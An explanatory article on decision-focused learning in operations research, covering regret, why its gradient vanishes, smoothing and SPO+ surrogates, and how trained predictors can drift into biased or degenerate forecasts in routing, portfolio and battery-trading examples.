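# How Decision-Focused Learning Fails: Models That Exploit Their Optimizer and Generalize Poorly

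## What is decision-focused learning, and why train a predictor on decisions?

Decision-focused learning (DFL) trains predictive models by scoring the decisions that follow from their predictions, rather than the accuracy of the predictions themselves. It draws on machine learning and operations research, the field that uses mathematical optimization to route vehicles, schedule machines and stock warehouses. These problems usually contain numbers that are unknown when the decision must be made, such as tomorrow's demand or the travel time on a road an hour from now. The standard practice, which researchers call predict-then-optimize, is to predict the missing numbers from data and pass the predictions to an optimizer, a program that finds the decision that would be best if the predictions were right.

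Most users of the pipeline train the predictor on prediction error alone, typically squared error, and add the optimizer only afterwards. This is called accuracy training, or two-stage learning. Two influential early papers trained the predictor on decisions instead. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, showed how to do this when the unknown numbers are costs that enter the problem linearly. Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe (2018), in *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline*, extended the idea to combinatorial problems, where the possible decisions are discrete, and called it "decision-focused learning". They reported that it often improved decisions even though its predictions were less accurate by the standard measures.

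### Choosing a route from predicted costs

Suppose a van has to cross a town whose streets form a grid. Before it leaves, the dispatcher knows features x, which are the hour, the weather and the day of the week, but not the travel times. The travel times form a list c with one entry per street. The five-by-five grid of junctions that Elmachtoub and Grigas use as a test problem has 40 streets, so its c has 40 entries. A predictor uses x to produce a predicted list, ĉ. A route is a list w with a 1 for each street on the route and a 0 for every other street, so its total travel time is c·w (multiply entry by entry, then add). The feasible set S contains every w that describes a real route across town. Given ĉ, the optimizer returns w*(ĉ), the member of S with the smallest ĉ·w.

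The van then drives w*(ĉ) but spends the true times c. Regret is the true cost of the chosen route minus the true cost of the best one:

regret = c·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c)

If the chosen route takes 34 minutes and the best would have taken 30, the regret is 4 minutes, whatever the predicted times were. Regret is never negative, and it is zero for a perfect prediction and for the many imperfect ones that still lead to the best route.

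*Decision-Focused Learning*, a survey by Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), gives a small example in which squared error doesn't match the quality of the decision. A buyer can take one of two items, whose true values are 2.5 and 3. A prediction of 1.5 and 3 has a squared error of 1 and leads to the right item. A prediction of 2.5 and 2 has the same squared error but leads to the wrong item, for a loss of 0.5. A prediction of 0.5 and 3 has a squared error of 4 but leads to the right item, with no loss. Underestimating the worse item or overestimating the better one does no harm.

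Training uses records of past cases, each pairing features x with the costs c that followed, and minimizes the average regret over them. This average is called the empirical regret because it compares each decision with the outcome that actually occurred. The dispatcher wants low expected regret, which means decisions that do well on average in the given circumstances. When the cost is linear, the average cost of a route given x equals its cost at the average travel times. The best decision given x is therefore the w that minimizes E[c | x]·w, where E[c | x] is the average of c among cases with those features. A predictor that outputs this conditional average exactly will lead to the best decisions possible from x, and the same average minimizes expected squared error. Training for accuracy should therefore be enough, and the case for any other method has to start from where this reasoning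 fails.

### When the better-fitting line gives the worse decision

Training a predictor for accuracy can lead to poor decisions when the predictor cannot represent the conditional average. Liu (2026), in the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning*, illustrates this with a choice between two routes. One has a fixed cost of 1, and the other has a random cost that depends on a single feature x, which ranges from 0 to 8. The traveller should switch routes where the expected cost of the uncertain route crosses 1, which happens near x = 1. Liu compares two straight-line predictions of the uncertain cost. The least-squares line fits the data much better but crosses 1 at x = 4, so a traveller who uses it takes the wrong route whenever x is between 1 and 4. The other line fits poorly but crosses 1 in the right place, so its decisions are close to optimal. Data from beyond x = 4 improve the cost forecast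 where the choice of route is already clear.

The straight-line predictor in this example can't fit the cost exactly because the cost follows a curve. Statisticians call a family of models well-specified if it contains the true relationship between features and outcomes, and misspecified if it does not. A misspecified model must be wrong somewhere, and the training loss determines where the errors fall.

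Suppose a fixed route costs 1 and an uncertain route costs x² on average, where x is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 8. The correct rule is to take the uncertain route when x is below 1. The straight line with the least squared error is 8x − 10.67, which reaches 1 at about x = 1.46. At x = 1.4, it predicts a cost of roughly 0.53, so the traveller takes the uncertain route at an average cost of 1.96, when the fixed route costs 1. The higher line 8x − 7 has a mean squared error more than 50% larger, but it reaches 1 at exactly x = 1, so every decision is correct. Both lines predict negative costs near x = 0, but these errors don't change the decision because the uncertain route is the right choice there anyway.

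The conflict arises because the predictor is misspecified. A model family that included x² could both fit the costs and place the threshold correctly. Experimenters therefore often misspecify the predictor on purpose. Elmachtoub and Grigas generate travel costs as a polynomial of the features and raise its degree from 1 to 8 while keeping the predictor linear, so a higher degree means more misspecification. Experimental results are mixed on how the two kinds of training compare as the misspecification and the amount of data vary.

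Training on decisions can also help when the model is not misspecified. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (Cameron, Hartford and colleagues, 2021) considers problems where several predicted quantities combine to make one cost, such as travel time multiplied by demand. Suppose time and demand are both 1 on half of all days and both 3 on the other half. Each averages 2, and the product of the averages is 4, but the average of the product is 5. A planner with perfect forecasts of both averages would wrongly prefer this option to one that reliably costs 4.5. Cameron and colleagues prove that the resulting gap between two-stage and end-to-end training has no upper limit in the worst case, even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. They also prove that the gap disappears when the predicted quantities enter the cost linearly. The gap arises because two-stage training fixes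 the average as the prediction target in advance, and the average may be the wrong summary of an uncertain quantity. The same problem arises when a shop decides how much stock to order. If the penalties for ordering too much and too little differ, the right forecast is usually a quantile of demand, not its mean.

### Why regret gives no gradient

Given all this, the obvious course is to train on regret directly. Neural networks learn by gradient descent: compute how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then move the parameters in the direction that lowers it. For a predictor with parameters θ, the chain rule splits that calculation into three factors:

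d(regret)/dθ = d(regret)/dw* × dw*/dĉ × dĉ/dθ

The first factor is simple, and standard software computes the last. The middle factor measures how the optimizer's decision changes when the predicted costs change slightly, and for linear problems it is almost always zero.

A linear program minimizes a linear cost subject to linear constraints, and it always has an optimal solution at one of the finitely many corners of its feasible set. The space of possible cost vectors therefore divides into cones, one for each corner, and every prediction inside a cone leads to the same decision. Adding a second to the predicted time on one street will almost never change the van's route, and doubling all 40 predictions never will. As a function of ĉ, regret is constant inside each cone, where its gradient is zero, and jumps at the boundaries between cones, where the gradient does not exist.

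*Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem to one variable. The task is to choose w between 0 and 1 to minimize c·w, where the true c is 4, so the best choice is w = 0. Any positive prediction of c leads to that choice and a regret of 0, while any negative prediction leads to w = 1 and a regret of 4. A prediction of −0.01 is much closer to producing the right decision than a prediction of −1000, but both have the same regret and a gradient of zero, so gradient descent cannot improve either one.

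Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026), in *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization*, study how average regret over the whole population of cases changes when an exactly right predictor acquires a small error of size ε. The error can change the decision only in cases within about ε of a boundary where the best decision changes. In those cases the two decisions have nearly the same objective value, so choosing the wrong one adds only about ε of regret. Multiplying the share of cases affected by the regret in each gives an average of order ε², so average regret forms a smooth bowl around the correct predictor. Their formula for the bowl's steepness multiplies three things along each boundary: how many cases lie there, how different the two decisions are, and the square of the part of the error that points across the boundary. In simulations on a triangle, a pentagon and a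 cube, regret grew with the error to a power between 1.980 and 2.016, close to the predicted 2.

This result gives a precise sense in which only some prediction errors matter. Squared error penalizes mistakes everywhere, while expected regret, for small errors, penalizes only those near a point where the decision should switch. But the bowl shape appears only when regret is averaged over the full population. Averaged over a finite training set, regret is still a step function, with smaller steps. Averaging over the randomness in the true costs while the prediction stays fixed doesn't help either. Liu notes that the expected loss is then still flat almost everywhere, because the decision depends only on ĉ.

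### Three ways to get a gradient

When the decision varies smoothly with the prediction, as it does in many problems with a strictly convex objective, software can differentiate through the optimizer directly. Linear and combinatorial problems lack this smoothness, so they need an additional technique.

One remedy is to smooth the optimizer. During training, Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe add the squared length of w, multiplied by a small constant μ, to the cost. The optimum then no longer has to be at a corner, and it moves continuously as the predictions change. Differentiating the conditions that define the optimum gives dw*/dĉ. At deployment, the user removes the extra term and solves the original problem.

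In the one-variable example, adding a smoothing term of μw²/2 with μ = 6 turns the jump in regret at zero into a slope that runs from −6 to 0. A prediction of −3 now gives w = 0.5, a regret of 2 and a nonzero gradient. A prediction of −7 still gives a regret of 4 and a zero gradient. Raising μ widens the sloped region, but if μ is much larger than the costs, the smoothed optimizer returns a w close to 0 for almost any prediction. Mandi and colleagues found the same trade-off in larger problems. In simulations of picking the most valuable of 5 to 100 items, the gradient of regret was zero at every smoothing strength below 1. Above 1 the gradient was nonzero, but the smoothed solution began to differ from the true one, slightly at 1.05 and by more than half the greatest possible distance at 5.

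Another remedy keeps the optimizer unchanged but adds random noise to its inputs. *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers* (Berthet, Blondel and colleagues, 2020) solves the problem for many noisy copies of the predicted costs and averages the decisions. Each single decision still jumps, but the probability of each decision changes gradually with the prediction, so the average is smooth. With standard normal noise in the one-variable example, a prediction of −1 leads to the wrong choice 84 percent of the time, for an average regret of about 3.4. Moving the prediction to −0.5 lowers these to 69 percent and about 2.8, so training has a slope to follow. The method works with any solver because it uses only the solutions.

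The size of the noise has the same role as μ above. When the noise is very small, the average decision is close to the original one, and estimates of its gradient from a limited number of draws become erratic. When the noise is large, the decision hardly depends on the prediction. Berthet and colleagues prove that the gradient of the average decision is never exactly zero, but it can be very small. At a prediction of −6 in the same example, the slope of the regret is about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

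The remaining approach gives up on regret as the training objective and puts a surrogate loss in its place, a function that is easier to minimize and tends to fall when regret falls. The best-known is the SPO+ loss of Elmachtoub and Grigas:

SPO+(ĉ, c) = max over w in S of (c − 2ĉ)·w + 2ĉ·w*(c) − c·w*(c)

The middle term is twice the predicted travel time of the route that was truly best, so training lowers the predicted times along that route. The maximum is large when some route's predicted time is low compared with its true time, so training raises the predicted times along such a route. The last term is the true time of the best route, which doesn't depend on the prediction and makes the loss zero when the prediction is perfect. A subgradient (the stand-in for a gradient where a function has corners) is 2(w*(c) − w*(2ĉ − c)), where w*(2ĉ − c) is the route that attains the maximum. Computing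 it takes two calls to the optimizer. The two routes' contributions cancel on streets they share, so each training step lowers the prediction only on streets unique to the truly best route and raises it only on streets unique to the other.

Elmachtoub and Grigas derive the formula from regret in three steps, none of which can lower the value. First, they subtract a multiple α of the predicted cost from the true cost, add it back outside the maximization over w, and let w range over the whole feasible set. With the best α for each case, the value still equals the regret. Second, they fix α at 2 for all cases. Third, they replace the predicted cost of the route with the lowest predicted cost with that of the route with the lowest true cost, which is at least as large. The result is an upper bound on regret that is convex in ĉ, so descent on ĉ cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Such minima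 can return when a neural network is trained to predict ĉ.

In the one-variable example, the SPO+ loss is 4 − 2ĉ for predictions below 2 and zero above. Its slope is the same at ĉ = −1000 as at ĉ = −0.01, so training moves both predictions in the right direction. The loss is still positive at ĉ = 1, where regret is zero, because SPO+ requires a margin and reaches zero only when the prediction clears the boundary by half the true cost. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that when the decision is a plain yes or no, regret becomes the count of classification errors and SPO+ becomes the hinge loss, which support vector machines minimize in place of that count.

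They also prove that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the model, minimizing SPO+ recovers the average cost vector and hence the best decisions. The proof assumes that the costs have a continuous distribution that is symmetric about its average, and that only one decision is optimal for that average. Squared error recovers the same average without requiring symmetry. The theorem therefore justifies SPO+ as a substitute for regret, but any reason to prefer it to accuracy training has to come from misspecification or limited data.

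### What "exploit" means

Each of these methods trains by making any parameter change that lowers its loss. In decision-focused training, the loss depends on the predictions only through the decisions they produce, or through a smooth substitute for those decisions, so much of what the predictions were supposed to describe doesn't affect it. A predictor exploits its optimizer when training settles on parameters that score well because of some property of the optimizer, the data or the loss, without the predictions being right about the quantities they are meant to estimate. "Exploits" doesn't imply intent. Elmachtoub and Grigas count "tricking" the optimization problem into near-optimal solutions as a strength of the method, and in Liu's two-route example it is one.

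The same freedom also causes failures. Predictions can drift far from the true costs, or score well by creating ties or changing scale without separating good decisions from bad ones. A model can fit the noise in past outcomes, or work for one set of constraints and fail when they change. It can also exploit the smoothed problem or surrogate used in place of regret during training. Related failures appear in the learned models that planning systems use to simulate their surroundings.

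## Why do the predictions stop describing the world?

Suppose a van can cross town by two routes, which take 10 and 12 minutes. A predictor that outputs (100, 200) has zero regret because it sends the van along the faster route. A predictor that outputs (−500, 900) also has zero regret, although no journey takes a negative time. A predictor that outputs (11.5, 11) is far more accurate, with a squared error of 3.25, compared with 43,444 for (100, 200) and over a million for (−500, 900). But it sends the van along the slower route, so its regret is 2 minutes.

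In statistics, a loss identifies a quantity when only the true value minimizes it. Expected squared error identifies the average travel times, but regret in this example identifies only which route is faster. The prediction (10, 12) has zero regret, and so does every other prediction whose first number is smaller. These predictions fill half the plane, and the loss doesn't distinguish between them, so where training ends up depends on where it started, the form of the predictor and the details of the training method.

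### How many predictions lead to the same decision

The cones described in the previous section, each holding the predictions that lead to one decision, are called normal cones. If the feasible set has corners w₁, …, wₘ, the normal cone of wⱼ contains every ĉ that satisfies

ĉ·(wₖ − wⱼ) ≥ 0 for every other corner wₖ

In words, no other corner looks cheaper under ĉ. Liu gives a bound that shows how lopsided the relation between accuracy and regret is:

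regret ≤ ‖ĉ − c‖ × ‖w*(ĉ) − w*(c)‖

A small prediction error guarantees small regret, but zero regret doesn't limit the prediction error, because the second factor is zero whenever ĉ and c lie inside the same cone, however far apart they are. Liu also proves that regret never falls as a prediction moves away from the truth in a straight line, though it need not rise. For example, regret stays at zero along the entire ray from (10, 12) through (−500, 900).

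Constraints can make whole dimensions of the prediction irrelevant to the decision. In the five-by-five grid of junctions from the previous section, suppose the van drives only east and south, from the north-west corner to the south-east. Adding five minutes to the predicted time on every street into a junction between those corners, and subtracting five from every street out of it, leaves every route's predicted total unchanged, because a route through the junction uses one street in and one street out, and other routes use none of these streets. Adding five minutes to both streets that leave the start lengthens every route equally, so the ranking of routes stays the same. Together these adjustments span 24 of the 40 dimensions of the prediction. The predicted street times could be wrong by hours in any of those dimensions, and the van would still take the best route.

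More data doesn't remove this freedom. Liu shows that the expected regret of a prediction ĉ exceeds the lowest achievable value by exactly μ·w*(ĉ) − μ·w*(μ), where μ is the average cost vector for the given features. This is the ordinary regret formula with μ in place of the observed costs, so even unlimited cases with the same features would reveal only which cone contains μ.

Varied features constrain the predictions somewhat, because the same predictor has to work for every case. In the earlier example, where a route costing x² on average competes with a route costing 1, a straight-line predictor leads to the correct decision every time only if it slopes upward and crosses 1 at x = 1. The line 8x − 7 does this, but so do 0.01x + 0.99 and 800x − 799, so regret doesn't determine how steep the line is.

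The SPO+ loss, which many practitioners minimize in place of regret, narrows the set of equivalent predictions but doesn't reduce it to one. With true times of (10, 12), it is zero at both (100, 200) and (−500, 900), because it requires only that the predicted gap between the routes be at least half the true gap. When travel times are noisy and the symmetry conditions given earlier hold, minimizing the average SPO+ loss recovers the true average gap of 2 minutes, but not the average times themselves. The van must take exactly one of the two routes, so adding 90 minutes to both predictions changes the terms of the loss by amounts that cancel, and (100, 102) scores exactly as well as (10, 12). When constraints force some total to be the same for every decision, SPO+ can recover the average costs only up to such shifts.

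### Which errors produce a gradient

So far the argument shows that wrong predictions can survive training. A theorem about gradients shows which errors survive. Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, consider problems of the form

minimize φ(z) + ĉ·z subject to Az = b and Gz ≤ h

where z is the decision and φ is a known convex cost. An inequality is active if it holds with equality at the chosen decision, like a budget that is fully spent. The theorem needs three assumptions:

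- The cost φ curves upward in every direction at the decision, so its matrix of second derivatives H is positive definite.
- The equality constraints and active inequalities are linearly independent.
- Every active inequality has a strictly positive multiplier, which means that the optimizer would gain by crossing it.

Under these assumptions, a small enough change in the prediction leaves the same constraints active. Stack the equality constraints and the active inequalities as the rows of a matrix J. Then

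gradient of regret = P(ĉ − c), where P = H⁻¹ − H⁻¹Jᵀ(JH⁻¹Jᵀ)⁻¹JH⁻¹

The gradient of squared error is, up to a constant, the prediction error ĉ − c. The gradient of regret is the same error after P transforms it in two ways. The factor H⁻¹ enlarges the parts of the error in directions where φ is nearly flat, since the decision moves furthest there. The rest of P removes any part that is a combination of the rows of J. The remaining error lies in the tangent space, the set of directions in which the decision can move without leaving an active constraint.

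The proof uses the chain rule. When the prediction changes by a small amount dĉ, the optimal decision changes by −P dĉ, so the gradient of regret is −P(∇φ(z) + c). At the optimum for the predicted costs, ∇φ(z) + ĉ = −Jᵀy, where y is the vector of multipliers, so ∇φ(z) + c = −(ĉ − c) − Jᵀy. Since PJᵀ = 0, the gradient of regret is P(ĉ − c).

The effect appears in the two-variable problem of minimizing ½‖z‖² + ĉ·z subject to z₁ + z₂ = 1. Here H is the identity matrix and J is the single row (1, 1), so P subtracts the average of the two errors from each. An error of (5, 5) becomes (0, 0). Both predicted costs are too high by the same amount and the variables must still sum to 1, so the decision doesn't change, and the regret and gradient are both zero. An error of (1, −1) passes through P unchanged and gives a gradient of (1, −1). If the true costs are (0, 0), this error moves the decision from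 the optimal (0.5, 0.5) to (−0.5, 1.5), for a regret of 1. The squared error of (5, 5) is 25 times that of (1, −1).

If the error starts at (6, 4), the sum of the two, gradient descent on the predictions removes the (1, −1) and then stops, leaving (5, 5). A neural network can do worse because its predictions share parameters. A step that corrects the part of the error that affects the loss usually changes the other part too, and nothing in the loss corrects that change. Accuracy can therefore get worse during training.

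The theorem is local, so an error that is irrelevant under it can matter once the active constraints change. If z₁ and z₂ also can't be negative, the error of (1, −1) pushes the decision to (0, 1), where the constraint z₁ ≥ 0 is active. J then has two independent rows, so P is zero and the gradient vanishes, even though the regret is 0.25. The gradient also vanishes at the corners of every linear program, which is the flatness described in the previous section. For linear problems, Lee, Jin and Lee therefore smooth the objective during training with a small multiple of ‖z‖², as Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe did.

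### Exaggerated returns in a stock portfolio

Portfolio choice shows what these free dimensions do to a real forecasting model. In mean-variance optimization, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, an investor chooses portfolio weights w to maximize

w·μ − λ wᵀΣw

where μ lists the expected returns of the assets, Σ is the covariance matrix that records how their returns vary together, and λ sets how strongly the investor dislikes risk. The weights sum to 1 and none is negative.

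*Return Prediction for Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (Lee, Bae and Jeon, 2024; published 2025) examines how decision-focused training changes predicted returns. The experiments used large American stocks from the Dow Jones 30 and the S&P 100, from January 2010 to December 2024. A four-layer neural network predicted the next day's returns from the previous 60 days of returns. The covariances came from the same 60 days and were not learned. The training loss was α times the portfolio regret plus (1 − α) times the squared error, so α = 0 trains only for accuracy and α = 1 is purely decision-focused. The experiments covered five values of α and four values of λ from 0.1 to 5, with five random seeds each.

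As α increased, regret on the test data fell and squared error rose steeply. The models systematically overestimated the returns of stocks that entered the portfolio and underestimated those of stocks left out, and the gap between the two groups widened with α. At α = 1 the predictions were so polarized that the study omits them from the plot comparing the groups.

Any noisy forecast can be expected to overestimate the chosen stocks somewhat, since an optimizer tends to pick stocks whose predicted returns are too high by chance, so the useful comparison is with accuracy training. Lee, Bae and Jeon tracked the three stocks with the highest average weights and the three with the lowest, at λ = 1. The errors for all six fluctuated around zero under accuracy training. Under pure decision-focused training, they stayed between 0.5 and 1.5 for the top three stocks throughout the test period, and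 between −1.5 and −0.5 for the bottom three. Even if these figures are percentage points, an overestimate of 0.5 a day would compound to more than triple the investment over a trading year.

The decision-focused models' portfolios became concentrated too. With each stock limited to a fifth of the money, a portfolio had to hold at least five. As risk aversion rose from λ = 0.1 to λ = 5, the accuracy-trained models' portfolios went from 6.1 stocks on average to 7.5, while the decision-focused models' portfolios held exactly five at every λ. With no limit on the weights, the accuracy-trained models' portfolios went from 1.4 stocks to 4.0, and the decision-focused models' portfolios held only one.

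Lee, Bae and Jeon read this as a sign that extreme concentration is optimal for the task, but inflated predictions could also explain it. Multiplying every predicted return by ten gives the same portfolio as dividing λ, the investor's risk aversion, by ten. If the predictions are exaggerated enough, the risk term hardly counts and changing λ has little effect on the portfolio.

Their explanation for the biases is the inverse covariance matrix. Without constraints, the best portfolio for a prediction μ̂ is Σ⁻¹μ̂/(2λ). Putting that into the objective and differentiating gives the direction in which training moves the prediction:

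Σ⁻¹(μ − μ̂)/(2λ)

Accuracy training corrects each stock's error separately, but here Σ⁻¹ mixes the errors of stocks whose returns are correlated. Suppose two stocks each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Σ⁻¹ multiplies the error by about 0.53 if the model is wrong by the same amount on both stocks, and by 10 if it is wrong by opposite amounts. Opposite errors matter more because the stocks are close substitutes, so the investor mainly needs to know which will do better.

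But this formula can't by itself explain lasting biases. Because Σ⁻¹ is invertible, the correction is zero only when the prediction is exactly right. Σ⁻¹ changes which errors training corrects fastest, but a flexible enough model trained this way would still end up predicting the true average returns. Lee, Bae and Jeon derive the formula only for the unconstrained problem and leave the constrained problem to future work.

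The PEAR theorem, named after Lee, Jin and Lee's method "Projected Error As Regret-gradient", suggests how predicted returns can drift from actual returns without changing the portfolio. If a stock already has zero weight, lowering its predicted return further has no effect because weights can't be negative. Raising the predicted return of a stock already at its maximum weight has no effect either, however large the increase. Adding the same amount to every prediction also leaves the portfolio unchanged, since the weights must sum to 1. These constraints let exaggerated predictions persist once training has produced them.

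### The case for useful bias

Lee, Bae and Jeon call the biases "features, not flaws", because the investor wants a good portfolio and the biased predictions produce one. Their results mostly support this. On the Dow stocks at λ = 1, the Sharpe ratio, which measures return per unit of risk, was 0.52 with pure accuracy training and 1.15 with half the weight on regret. Across both groups of stocks and all four values of λ, models trained with some weight on regret had a higher Sharpe ratio than those trained only for accuracy in 27 of 32 comparisons. But the results don't support the stronger claim that more bias is better. Pure decision-focused training, which produced the most extreme biases, had the best Sharpe ratio in only two of the eight settings.

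Like the shop ordering stock, a power grid operator faces unequal penalties, since a shortage usually costs much more than idle generators. A deliberately high demand forecast can allow for this. In *Application-Driven Learning*, Dias Garcia, Street and colleagues (2021) point out that California's grid operator already routinely raises its hour-ahead and 15-minute load forecasts by hand. They criticize such adjustments as informal and opaque, and propose learning the forecast and the reserve requirement together by minimizing the cost of operating the system. They prove that, as the amount of data grows, the method converges to the forecast with the lowest expected cost among those the chosen model can produce. On this view, decision-focused training makes an existing bias more transparent, because a published procedure replaces an operator's judgement.

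*Value-Oriented Forecast Combinations for Unit Commitment* (2025), which studies how to choose which power plants to run, adds a practical reason: biasing the forecast improves the decision without requiring changes to the scheduling software. In *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios* (2026), decision-focused training cut the cost of running a small German test grid by 2.82%, even though the energy score, a standard measure of error for probabilistic forecasts, was 18.5% worse than with accuracy training.

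These are good arguments as long as only the optimizer uses the prediction. The number is then a control setting, a bit like the position of a thermostat dial, and it makes little sense to ask whether it is true. But the number is usually still labeled "expected demand" or "predicted return" in a database, and other people and programs use it as an estimate of that quantity.

### Other users of the same prediction

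Someone checking an accuracy-trained model's predictions before the van leaves can take a travel time of −500 minutes as a sign that something has broken, perhaps a sensor or a unit conversion. But a decision-focused model may predict −500 minutes as an ordinary result of successful training. The checker can then no longer tell a fault from a harmless quirk, and will probably learn to ignore both.

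An auditor has a harder task, because the misleading number may look plausible. In *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio*, Fonseca (2026) works out which errors matter when a model predicts a covariance matrix and the investor wants the portfolio with the least variance. With p assets, the matrix has p² entries. Fonseca proves that, for small errors, the regret depends on only p − 1 combinations of the errors in those entries. For 30 assets, that is 29 combinations of 900 errors. Doubling every entry, for instance, doesn't change the portfolio.

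Suppose two uncorrelated assets each have a variance of 1. The best portfolio is half of each, and its variance is 0.5. A model that wrongly predicts a correlation of −0.9 still recommends half of each, because the assets' variances are equal, so its regret is zero. But it predicts a portfolio variance of 0.05, a tenth of the true figure. The investor holds the right portfolio but badly underestimates how much money it could lose. An auditor who tests only the quality of the decision will pass this model, and testing the accuracy of its predictions would catch the error but also reject models whose errors are harmless.

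The same kind of error can cause a direct loss when a second decision relies on the prediction. Suppose the dispatcher also cancels any delivery that is predicted to take more than 30 minutes. With the prediction (100, 200), the dispatcher chooses the right route but then cancels a trip that would have taken 10 minutes.

Mukherjee and Panda (2026), in *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*, document a less obvious version of this in electricity trading. A battery owner earns money by charging when power is cheap and discharging when it is dear. Much of what a forecast contains is irrelevant to that plan. *When Forecast Accuracy Fails* (2026), another study of battery trading, notes that two forecasts that lead to the same charging schedule earn the same revenue, and recommends judging forecasts by whether they put the prices in the right order. The general level of prices matters especially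 little. If the battery ends the day with the charge it started with, adding an amount k to every price changes the profit of a schedule by

−k(1 − η)T

where η is the share of energy that survives charging and discharging, and T is the amount of energy charged. For a lossless battery, η is 1 and the level has no effect at all. For a battery with η = 0.85, Mukherjee and Panda calculated which shift of a regression forecast would minimize the SPO+ loss on Indian market data. The answer was 573 rupees per megawatt-hour, but making the shift lowered the loss by less than 19 rupees a day, out of about 5,500. A loss that flat gives training very little guidance about the level.

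The forecast's level does matter afterwards, because Indian regulators cap the market price. A forecast above the cap can't come true, so a sensible operator might cut it down to the cap. This always brings the forecast closer to the real price, but it can make the decision worse. Suppose the real prices in two periods are 5 and 10, the cap is 10, and a round of trading costs 4. A forecast of (7, 14) is too high, but its spread is 7, so the battery trades and earns 10 − 5 − 4 = 1. Cutting the forecast to (7, 10) lowers its mean squared error from 10 to 2, but it also lowers the predicted spread to 3. That is less than the cost of trading, so the battery stays idle and earns nothing.

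In the year that Mukherjee and Panda used for tuning, their basic SPO+ model overestimated the price level by about 2,450 rupees per megawatt-hour. Its regret was 652,000 rupees a year per megawatt of battery when its forecasts were clipped, and 564,000 when they were not. Clipping increased the regret only because training had left the price level wrong. When they replaced that level with an ordinary regression's and kept the rest of the forecast, the regret fell to 493,000 and clipping no longer made any difference.

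This failure was avoidable, because most of the overestimate came from stopping training early. Training for 5,000 steps per update instead of 150 reduced it to 427 rupees, although the model had included a squared-error term from the start. In the later test period, the predicted level was nearly right even with 150 steps. The experiment still counts against the claim that the biases are simply useful, because the overestimate served no purpose, barely affected the loss, and became expensive after a routine clean-up step. Predictions suited to only one use also cause trouble when the constraints of the original problem change, which a later section covers.

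### When the predictions stay accurate anyway

Decision-focused training doesn't always ruin the predictions. Lee, Jin and Lee measured the mean squared error of several methods on two standard tasks: finding the shortest path across the 40-street grid and filling a knapsack from 100 items of uncertain value. As in Elmachtoub and Grigas's experiments, the predictors were linear and a higher polynomial degree means worse misspecification. The table shows the average error over five seeds for accuracy training and three decision-focused methods. The "perturbed optimizer" method uses a loss based on the random-noise technique of Berthet and colleagues.

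| Training method | Path, degree 2 | Path, degree 8 | Knapsack, degree 2 | Knapsack, degree 4 | Knapsack, degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.00 | 4.59 | 0.18 | 2.67 | 139.42 |
| PEAR | 0.01 | 5.23 | 2.54 | 12.95 | 187.62 |
| SPO+ | 0.31 | 6.24 | 4.59 | 5.82 | 141.33 |
| Perturbed optimizer | 1.78 | 5.64 | 8.97 | 8.96 | 181.77 |

On the shortest-path task, PEAR's predictions are almost as accurate as those of accuracy training, but on the knapsack task they are several times worse at degrees 2 and 4. SPO+'s knapsack error is about 25 times that of accuracy training at degree 2, where a linear model could have been nearly right, but only about 1% higher at degree 8, where every linear model was badly wrong.

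Lee, Jin and Lee attribute the difference between the tasks to their structure. Finding the best path requires good estimates of how neighbouring streets compare, while filling a knapsack depends more on the ranking of the items than on their exact values. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. Regret on the grid does not depend on 24 of the 40 dimensions, so minimizing regret alone does not make the predictions accurate in those.

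But PEAR's training updates also include some of the error that P removes. Lee, Jin and Lee add it back, scaled to a tenth of the length of the regret gradient, because that gradient is often weak on linear problems. This addition pushes the predictions toward the truth in exactly the dimensions that regret doesn't constrain. It may explain much of the accuracy on the grid, but when Lee, Jin and Lee tested different strengths of it, they reported regret, not prediction error. It didn't keep the knapsack predictions accurate, though.

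By the theorem, P is H⁻¹ when no constraint is active, and the gradient then vanishes only when the prediction is exactly right. Each independent active constraint removes one dimension in which training can correct an error. Predictions are therefore most likely to stay accurate when few constraints are active and the decision responds smoothly to every predicted value.

A portfolio that picks 10 stocks out of 100, with none at a maximum weight, is close to the opposite extreme. Ninety weights are zero and the budget is fully spent, so on any one day training on regret can correct the predictions in only 9 of 100 dimensions. The excluded stocks change from day to day, so the corrections reach more dimensions over time, but evidently not enough to keep the predictions accurate. In Lee, Jin and Lee's portfolio test, which used S&P 100 stocks from 2010 to 2024, the normalized squared error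 was 1.105 when training for accuracy and between 1.457 and 1.493 with PEAR and two other decision-focused methods.

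## Which solutions score well without having learned the problem?

The predictions in the previous section were wrong about travel times but right about which route was faster. A predictor can also reach a low training loss without learning which route is faster, because of ties, scale or another feature of the setup. Researchers call this a degenerate solution. Some degenerate solutions minimize the training loss, so a better training algorithm would still find them. In other cases, better predictors exist but training stops before reaching them.

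### Ties and the zero prediction

Suppose the predictor outputs (0, 0) for two routes that really take 10 and 12 minutes. Both routes look equally good, so the regret is 0 if the optimizer returns the first route and 2 if it returns the second. W*(ĉ) denotes the set of all decisions that are optimal under the prediction ĉ. Elmachtoub and Grigas point out that if the loss may use any member of this set, always predicting zero gets a perfect score on every problem, because W*(0) contains every feasible decision.

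A real dispatcher couldn't benefit from this, because picking the right route from a tie requires knowing the true times. But the training records contain those times, and training can exploit them when it is written as one optimization problem over both the model's parameters and the decisions, requiring only that each decision be optimal for its prediction. In this setup, called the optimistic formulation, the solver can break each tie in whichever way lowers the loss. Jiménez, Pagnoncelli and Yaman (2025) note in *Pessimistic bilevel optimization approach for decision-focused learning* that an earlier method of this kind needed an extra quadratic penalty to avoid degenerate solutions.

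Plausible predictions can tie too. A forecast of (11, 11) is off by only a minute on each route but doesn't show which is faster, and its regret is also 0 if the optimizer breaks the tie in favor of the faster route.

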